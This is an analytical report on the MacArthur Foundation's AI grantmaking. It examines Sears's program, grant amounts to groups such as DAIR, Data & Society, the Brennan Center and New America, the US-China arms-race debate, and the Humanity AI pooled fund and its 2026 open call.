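Sears gave a different reason for funding DAIR in his essay on affirmative visions of technology, published in the MacArthur Foundation's *Reflections on Community, Collaboration, and Justice* (2023). He began by acknowledging that outside critics had achieved a good deal. Researchers had exposed bias in automated decisions, and regulators and engineers had begun to respond. Work on social media had also led to a better understanding of its harms.

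But Sears argues that regulation and accountability "primarily act to delimit what can and cannot be done". A rule against biased hiring software doesn't specify what good hiring software would look like, or whether employers should use such software at all. He therefore wants philanthropy to fund both criticism and the design of alternatives, and names DAIR and People's Tech Project as grantees "pioneering this space". He admits that the program is early in its exploration.

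The contrast between limiting and designing is too sharp. Rules can force invention, as when US limits on car exhaust pushed manufacturers to adopt catalytic converters in the 1970s. A law that requires a company to explain its decisions may similarly lead engineers to build a system that can be explained. Sears is more convincing about cases where no company has a reason to build the thing. A speech tool for a language with few speakers may never make money, and banning bad speech tools won't get it built.

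The grants follow Sears's argument only in part. MacArthur's pages for the three groups show roughly $3.2 million for 2023 through 2025. DAIR received about a quarter of that, at a yearly rate close to Data & Society's, which is substantial support for a young institute. But imagining alternatives is only one of DAIR's three areas of work, and MacArthur let it spend the money on the other two as well. Data & Society and Upturn mostly investigate existing technology and try to influence the rules for it, so most of the money for the three groups went to the kind of work that he said was not enough.

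The program's strategy no longer includes the phrase. Sears and Castleberry still write about building "alternative pathways for AI", but none of the three current approaches is about designing new technology.

### Whether the grantees belong to a field

In *Oversight to Advance a People Centered Future with AI*, Sears and Castleberry write that in 2020 "data showed" that the people and organizations doing this work did not identify as a field. They say this has changed significantly and that there is now "an emerging, if fragile, ecosystem". They don't cite the 2020 data or say who collected them.

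Other research from those years makes the starting point plausible. The Open Technology Institute's *The Technology and Social Justice Field Scan* describes a project to find out who was working on technology for social good and what they needed. MacArthur helped fund the project through the NetGain Partnership, and practitioners guided its methods and analysis. More Than Code's *Executive Summary* shows that there was little agreement even on a name for the work. The researchers sorted 215 terms. Forty people chose "free software", one of the most popular, followed by "open data" with 37.

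Many participants identified with one label and rejected a related one. Some associated "civic tech" with a mostly white, male and US-centered group that trusted existing institutions. Participants disagreed about who the work was for and who should lead it, and a funder can't settle those disagreements just by supplying a better word or paying for meetings.

The Ford Foundation lists a study with a similar result, based on 17 interviews with academics and practitioners, who said that public interest technology lacked shared principles and goals and had no definition as an academic discipline. *Tech X Belonging*, a Covid-era report on fairness in technology, has a chapter on a "diverse and disconnected field".

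All of this research covers much more than AI, however. When the Beeck Center (2021), at Georgetown University, surveyed public interest technology workers in late 2020, its definition included civil servants, charities and private vendors. Such people are unlikely to think of themselves as one field. Researchers who studied fairness and accountability in AI were a narrower group and had held their own annual conference since 2018. Sears and Castleberry may be right about the 2020 grantees as a whole but wrong about the AI researchers among them.

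Their account of the present is harder to check because they switch from "field" to "ecosystem". They use "field" to mean something people identify with. In 2022 the MacArthur Foundation defined the ecosystem as everyone who works on these issues or is "connected in some way to the work". People can belong to such an ecosystem without knowing it, and by this definition one already existed in 2020. To show a change, someone would have to ask a comparable group the 2020 question again. The meetings that Upturn and Data & Society organized show that the groups were in contact, but MacArthur paid for the meetings, so they don't show that the groups would keep cooperating without its money.

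There is better evidence that the ecosystem is fragile. The MacArthur Foundation reported that many organizations it supports lost resources and staff in 2025, and that many nonprofits closed. Its account covers all its programs and gives no separate figure for technology.

### An evaluation without public findings

Social Policy Research Associates, a firm that MacArthur had hired by June 2022 to evaluate the program, may be able to answer some of these questions. Walker-Craig (2025), a CV by a former senior associate who managed the qualitative work, describes an evaluation with 50 interviews of grantees and other people close to the program. It looks at five features of a strong field:

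- composition, or who takes part
- connectivity, or how they relate to each other
- a knowledge base
- adaptive capacity, which includes a shared political analysis and the ability to respond to threats
- infrastructure, which includes diverse sources of funding

These match the five outcomes in the 2022 strategy almost exactly. The design is "developmental", meaning the evaluators advise the staff while the program is still changing rather than waiting to grade it at the end. That is more useful to Sears's team than to an outsider who wants a verdict. In interviews, grantees may also hesitate to criticize a foundation they hope will fund them again. MacArthur says it protects their anonymity, which helps.

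Walker-Craig dates this work from 2023, so it can't be the source of the 2020 data. It could still show whether grantees now see themselves as a field, but MacArthur appears not to have published any findings. MacArthur promises in *Our Approach to Evaluation* to share reports on its website and through Candid, a database of nonprofit information. The program's current page repeats the promise but no longer names the evaluator. Keeping the results private would be awkward for a program that wants outsiders to evaluate AI companies' systems.

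Even if the full evaluation were published, it would not show whether Upturn made good use of its $2.455 million, because MacArthur evaluates its strategies as a whole and never individual grants. This approach makes some sense, since the effects of unrestricted money are hard to trace.

### Dependence on a few foundations

Flexible grants free a group from a funder's plans for particular projects, but the group still depends on the funder's money. Data & Society lists 23 funders for 2023 and 2024 but doesn't include amounts, so the list doesn't show whether two or three of them supply most of the budget.

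The 23 funders are also not fully independent of one another. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People Centered Future* names ten foundations, seven of which are among the 23, including Ford, Mellon, Omidyar and MacArthur. Another of the 23, the Public Interest Technology Infrastructure Fund, is a project of New Venture Fund, which passes on other donors' money. Sears wrote in *Navigating the Rise of Advanced AI with Governance* that the program would "further align our grantmaking with like-minded funders". Coordination saves a small institute from writing a different proposal for every foundation. It also means that if these funders lose interest in a subject together, a grantee may have few others to turn to.

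The risk is greater because eight of the grants on the list were due to end in 2026, and only the Knight Foundation's ran beyond that year. Data & Society has therefore had to replace or renew a large part of its funding within a short period. The MacArthur Foundation has since announced a further $500,000 for it.

The obvious alternatives also have problems. Microsoft was on the list in several years up to 2017, but an institute that studies AI companies has good reason not to take their money again. The National Science Foundation was the only government agency among the 23, and federal support became much less dependable in 2025. Selling research to clients would bring back the restrictions that operating grants are meant to remove.

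To cushion the shock, the MacArthur Foundation raised its payout to at least 6 percent for 2025 and 2026, above the roughly 5 percent of assets that US law requires of private foundations. The foundation's *Stepping Up Takes Many Forms* calls this a "countercyclical strategy of providing more in a time of need". Foundations that live off endowments are better placed to do this when government cuts its spending than in a stock market crash, which would shrink most of their endowments just as the need grew.

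Shevin and Johnson (2026) argue in *Funders Must Rethink How to Lead Through Tech-Inflected Uncertainty* that technology funders rely on tools "designed for certainty and control". Operating grants partly address this, because a group doesn't have to predict in 2024 what it will need to study in 2026. But the funder still decides whether to renew the grant, and a longer commitment would reduce that control more than a flexible budget does. Knight's support for Data & Society runs to 2029, while MacArthur has never given any of these three groups an operating grant longer than three years.

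The 2022 strategy treated this as a problem to solve. One of its five intended outcomes was for the ecosystem to have "sustainable mechanisms and resources" of its own, and the evaluators were to look at whether funding was diverse. The MacArthur Foundation's current strategy has no such outcome, although all its goals depend on groups staying open long enough to do the work.

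## Grants on national security, and the joint funds of 2023 to 2026

The program also funds work on AI in national security and foreign policy. The MacArthur Foundation still calls this funding an exploration, outside the three main approaches of its current strategy, although several groups have already received a second grant. Sears gave the reasons in his January 30, 2025, essay on talk of an "AI arms race".

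### The argument against an arms race

Sears says it is dangerous to describe the United States and China as racing to build ever more advanced AI, with the winner becoming the superior power. He says leading US companies embrace this story because they and their investors stand to profit. These companies also want government contracts and a say in regulation. Sears expected a period of geopolitical instability and hurried decisions, in which governments could easily discard rules on safety and rights.

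He also argues that poorly supervised AI can make a country less secure. Military, intelligence and police agencies already use AI for surveillance, threat assessment and warfare, and these systems sometimes give false information. An agency that acts on a false threat assessment gains no advantage over China. This is the stronger part of his argument, because it holds even if the race with China is real.

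Some evidence also supports the claim about companies. The day after President Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Scale AI sells data and software for building AI systems, and the US military is a customer.

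After talking to experts in various fields, Sears listed six things that work on AI and security needs. He didn't match them to grantees, but MacArthur's grant descriptions suggest some pairings:

- More ideas for policymakers that put the public interest first: the Council on Foreign Relations and Tech Policy Press
- A broader view of who counts as an expert: Tech Policy Press, which mentors and publishes new writers
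- Stronger civil society networks: a University of Cambridge project whose first grant was partly for field-building
- Global work that includes experts from "global majority" countries, meaning roughly Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East: no clear match
- Scrutiny of the ties between the technology industry and governments: the Brennan Center for Justice
- A shared vocabulary that "centers humanity": no clear match

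The fourth need is the most awkward gap. Cambridge's project is about global cooperation, but Cambridge is a British university, and the Council, the Brennan Center, Tech Policy Press and New America are all American.

### What the security grantees received

| Grantee | Year | Amount | Length | Purpose | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations | 2024 | $600,000 | 2 years | Flexible support for its technology initiative | $300,000 |
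| Council on Foreign Relations | 2024 | $20,000 | 1 year 2 months | One-day meeting on AI and national security policy | |
| University of Cambridge | 2023 | $500,000 | 3 years 2 months | Starting a project on AI and geopolitics | $158,000 |
| University of Cambridge | 2026 | $600,000 | 2 years | The same project | $300,000 |
| Brennan Center | 2024 | $450,000 | 3 years | Flexible support for its Liberty and National Security program | $150,000 |
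| Tech Policy Press | 2024 | $300,000 | 2 years | General operating support | $150,000 |
| Tech Policy Press | 2026 | $600,000 | 3 years | General operating support | $200,000 |
| New America | 2023 | $900,000 | 2 years | Flexible support for its technology and democracy work | $450,000 |
| New America | 2025 | $1,700,000 | 2 years | Flexible support for the same work | $850,000 |

The Council on Foreign Relations is a think tank and membership organization at the center of the US foreign policy establishment. MacArthur Foundation's *Council on Foreign Relations* page lists grants going back to 1982, many of them on nuclear weapons and regional security. Funding the council is a sensible way to reach officials, though an odd way to widen the circle of experts. The 2024 money helped set up an initiative with four parts: education for policymakers on new technology, US security, international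 governance, and the effects of US domestic decisions on other countries.

Cambridge's grants go through the university's American fundraising charity. In 2023 MacArthur described the project as taking "a rights-based approach to AI and geopolitics". By 2026 it was calling the project a "pragmatic, evidence-driven alternative" to fears of an arms race, according to the foundation's *Cambridge In America* page. The same page lists $1 million from 2025 for a tool that helps policymakers find and summarize research. That grant is unrelated to geopolitics and doesn't belong in the total.

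The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, has the most specific agenda. It wants a lasting ban on government uses of AI that have not been shown to work, have not been adequately tested, or threaten civil rights in ways safeguards can't fix. MacArthur Foundation's *Brennan Center for Justice* page also lists full enforcement of existing rules and greater public awareness as goals. Enforcement looked more promising in 2024 than after the change of government, but the support is flexible, so the center can spend more of it on the other two goals.

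Tech Policy Press is a nonprofit publication on technology and democracy. The MacArthur Foundation's *Tech Policy Press* page describes AI governance as one key issue in Tech Policy Press's work, but the publication's budget for AI alone isn't public. On its *About Us* page, the publication discloses MacArthur's funding and acknowledges that it sometimes runs pieces by people whose organizations share its funders. It says it makes editorial decisions independently of those relationships.

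Sears writes that grants to New America and Kaiji are meant to "assess and reimagine" relations between the United States and China. New America's figures are the hardest to interpret, because none of the entries on MacArthur Foundation's *New America Foundation* page mentions China in connection with AI, and the two large grants cover work ranging from digital public infrastructure to training technologists. MacArthur doesn't seem to have published a grant record under Kaiji's name, so the amount is unknown. A fiscal sponsor may have received the grant.

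Excluding New America and Kaiji, the grants in the table total $3.07 million. MacArthur had committed $1.87 million of that by the time Sears wrote his essay.

### Whether the race is real

Many security scholars would say that the competition exists whether or not companies profit from talking about it. *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025) dates its current phase to late 2022, when the Biden administration first restricted exports of advanced chips and, a month later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. In Williams's account, stories of American leadership collapsed in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that rivaled the best US ones. Sears's essay, published that month, doesn't mention DeepSeek.

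China is also competing for influence over other countries' technology. It has set up a World AI Cooperation Organization and plans about 5,000 training opportunities through bodies such as the African Union and BRICS, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). President Xi Jinping presents this as help for poorer countries. Cronin argues in *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap* that a government that adopts Chinese models, standards and infrastructure together will find it hard to switch to others.

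The case against restraint is that if American developers slow down and Chinese developers don't, the most capable systems may end up under a government that US voters and courts have no power over. A head start could also be hard to reverse if AI speeds up the development of better AI. Sears doesn't say in his essay what the United States should do if China keeps racing.

But "restraint" covers very different policies. The Brennan Center's proposed ban on untested government AI would do little to weaken the United States in a contest with China, since a tool that doesn't work is no advantage. Limits on training the most powerful models, however, could let a rival catch up or pull ahead. Most of what Sears's grantees propose seems to carry little of that risk. Cronin's warning doesn't count against such rules either, and a country choosing between American and Chinese systems might well prefer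 the ones with better safeguards.

When restraint would put one country at a disadvantage, the obvious answer is an agreement that binds both sides. Before Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued for talks on the grounds that Chinese models would soon have dangerous capabilities like those of American ones, and that people could misuse either kind anywhere. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress urged officials to use a dialogue planned for September to discuss jointly slowing development. Both pieces take the rivalry seriously and still favor cooperation, which is a stronger position than treating the race mainly as a sales pitch. Official talks also make the work MacArthur pays for at Cambridge and New America more useful, though there is no evidence that its grantees caused the talks.

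MacArthur's president, Palfrey, has since taken up Sears's theme in *Countering the AI Arms Race*. He argues that earlier cooperation shows the race isn't inevitable, and cites the AI principles the G20 adopted in 2019 and the Global Partnership on AI. These examples are weak, because neither obliges a government to hold back a system it wants. Palfrey also offers collaboration among foundations as "a blueprint for global powers", but foundations have no armies and lose little when another succeeds. His comparison with climate change is better, because foundations helped fund countries that lacked the technical capacity to act on it, and a similar fund could help smaller countries test AI systems. The essay first appeared in an anthology from the Cambridge project, so it isn't independent support for the project's outlook.

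### The $10 million of February 2026

On February 12, 2026, the MacArthur Foundation announced eight aligned grants, which it makes from its own budget and counts toward the goals of Humanity AI.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | $2,000,000 | Expanding its work on national security and AI |
| Brookings Institution | $2,000,000 | Helping decision-makers understand AI and write policy for it |
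| London School of Economics | $2,000,000 | A global forum on AI and social science |
| New America | $1,000,000 | The "Shangri La Series", a global dialogue on shared AI challenges, and related work on geopolitics |
| Pulitzer Center | $1,000,000 | Expanding a network of journalists who report on AI's effects |
| Washington Center for Equitable Growth | $1,000,000 | Research on measuring AI's effects on the economy and workers |
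| Data & Society | $500,000 | Civic engagement and public conversations about AI |
| Human Rights Data Analysis Group | $500,000 | New AI infrastructure for civil society |

The announcement doesn't include the length of the grants, so their yearly value is unknown. AI Now's award is larger than all of MacArthur's grants to the institute from 2016 through 2025 combined. Together, the AI Now and New America awards total $3 million for work on security and geopolitics, about as much as the Council, Cambridge, the Brennan Center and Tech Policy Press received in the seven grants above.

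In 2024, AI Now researchers Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West and the institute's co-founder Meredith Whittaker argued that policymakers had concentrated on whether AI could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon and had neglected its existing military uses in surveillance and targeting. Commercial models are trained on large datasets that include personal information, which an adversary could exploit, and using a model in a military system gives attackers another way in. The three concluded that it may be necessary to keep military systems separate from commercial models. This is a security reason not to buy from the companies that promote an AI race with China, even if China is a threat.

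MacArthur filed the announcement under AI Opportunity rather than under Sears's program. According to its *AI Opportunity* page, the newer program will focus on AI, the economy and jobs, especially for young people in Chicago, and on community-centered AI and nonprofits' use of AI. It will also contribute to Humanity AI.

AI Opportunity had no director when the awards were made. The recruitment notice for its first, Perrett Laver's *Director, AI Opportunity*, stayed open until March 8, almost a month later. Somebody else must have chosen the recipients, and Sears may well have chosen some of them. AI Now, Data & Society and New America already had grants from his program, which already covered national security. The research on workers fits AI Opportunity better. MacArthur doesn't say who made the choices, so the $10 million belongs in the foundation's total but not in the total for Sears's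 program.

The two programs will probably continue to overlap. In its job notice *Director, AI Opportunity*, the MacArthur Foundation says it expects the new director to work with Sears and the head of Humanity AI on strategy for the pooled fund, through which several foundations make grants jointly.

### From the 2023 pledge to Humanity AI

MacArthur joined its first large collaboration on AI in November 2023. In *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* (2023), which it filed under Sears's program, MacArthur announced that ten foundations would align their grants with a framework from Vice President Kamala Harris. The foundations had five priorities: democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, workers, accountability for AI companies, and international rules.

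The MacArthur Foundation wrote that the foundations were "already investing more than $200 million" in these priorities. The money was therefore at least partly existing spending, not a new fund. No joint body held it, and each foundation continued to make its own grants.

The next joint fund, Current AI, started at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. According to the MacArthur Foundation, a founding partner, it began with $400 million from governments, technology companies and foundations, and aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years. It plans to pay for useful datasets, open standards and tools, and methods for auditing AI. The company funding is in slight tension with Sears's warning about relying on companies, though a shared dataset can be valuable whoever paid for it. MacArthur hasn't said how much of the $400 million it supplied.

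Ten foundations launched Humanity AI that October and promised $500 million over five years for projects on democracy, education, culture, work and security. The MacArthur Foundation uses "security" broadly, to include driverless cars and automated lending decisions as well as safety from larger threats.

Humanity AI combines the two earlier models. Its members make their own aligned grants, as under the 2023 pledge, and also pay into a pooled fund. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* reported that members would first coordinate their own grants and then pool money the following year. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a charity that manages money for other donors, is the fiscal sponsor.

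By early December 2026 the pooled fund had announced about $18 million, under 4 percent of the promised $500 million. Unless the pool grows much larger, most of Humanity AI will consist of grants that ten foundations choose separately. The foundations might have made some of those grants without the initiative, and outsiders cannot tell which.

### The pooled fund's first round

The fund made its first awards on May 12, 2026. The Ford Foundation put the total at more than $18 million, but that included $10 million for an open call that hadn't started. The actual awards came to $8 million, in two parts:

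- Ten grants of $500,000, to AI Now, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice, the Council on Foreign Relations, the Distributed AI Research Institute, Kinfolk Tech, Partnership on AI, the Pulitzer Center, Student Defense and TechEquity
- $3 million for AI Civics, a project that Data & Society leads on how communities can have a say in the use of AI

AI Civics will start with meetings in public libraries, through a partnership with the Digital Public Library of America. The announcement gives the total as 12 grantees, presumably the ten plus these two partners.

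The grants differ more in purpose than in amount. Student Defense will write guidance for colleges that are adopting AI, particularly those with few resources. Kinfolk Tech uses art and technology to change how people remember the past. The Council's grant funds LEAD AI, an initiative on AI policy and security. Partnership on AI listed the early assessment of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, among the problems it is working on.

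MacArthur had already funded at least five of the ten: AI Now, the Council, the Distributed AI Research Institute, Partnership on AI and the Pulitzer Center. Together with Data & Society's project, these five account for up to $5.5 million of the $8 million. Foundations tend to back groups they know, and the first round mostly strengthened an existing network. The fund chose these grantees before it had an executive director. Beth Goldberg took that job in July after eight years at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds free technology, according to Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026).

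### Counting each dollar once

Suppose MacArthur pays $1 million into the pooled fund and the fund grants $1 million to AI Now. Adding the two amounts gives $2 million, but AI Now receives only $1 million. Crediting the whole grant to MacArthur is also wrong if other foundations paid into the fund.

Aligned grants cause a different confusion, because aligned and pooled grants both count toward the $500 million. In 2026 AI Now was due to receive $2 million directly from MacArthur and a separate $500,000 from the pool, for a total of $2.5 million. MacArthur's contribution to that total is the full $2 million plus an unknown fraction of the $500,000.

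The Council's LEAD AI likewise has funding both from the Packard Foundation and from a pool of which Packard is a founding partner. Packard's *Council on Foreign Relations* (2026) records $150,000 over 12 months for LEAD AI, on the ethics of AI in war and surveillance. The pool gave LEAD AI $500,000.

MacArthur hasn't published its share of the pool. The best clue is *Chicago Commitment*, a page by the grant-data company Kindora, which lists $10 million from MacArthur to Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors for AI governance. This could be a payment into Humanity AI's pool, but Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors handles money for many projects, and the entry doesn't show which one received it. The sum is also easy to confuse with the $10 million of aligned grants or the $10 million open call.

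### The open call

Humanity AI opened the call on September 10, 2026, and took applications until October 21. It doesn't appear to have announced any winners by early December. Grants run for up to three years and range from $75,000 to $1 million, so the money could support as few as ten projects or more than 130.

The call departs from the invitation-only grants that Sears's program makes. Humanity AI (2026) sought applicants "who have not typically seen themselves as having a role in shaping AI", and wanted the people affected by the technology to lead the work. For example, a teachers' group could propose rules for AI in schools, or warehouse workers could organize against automated surveillance.

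Parts of Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) are close to Sears's current strategy. The call suggests evaluations that focus on overlooked communities, and audits that check whether AI systems work as intended. It gives priority to models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Outsiders can examine these models more thoroughly than ones available only through a company's website.

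The call covers education, work and culture, but leaves out democracy and security, two of Humanity AI's five subjects. It also excludes research-only projects and is limited to work with communities in the United States. A new group that wants to study military AI or relations with China still has to wait for an invitation from MacArthur or find another funder.
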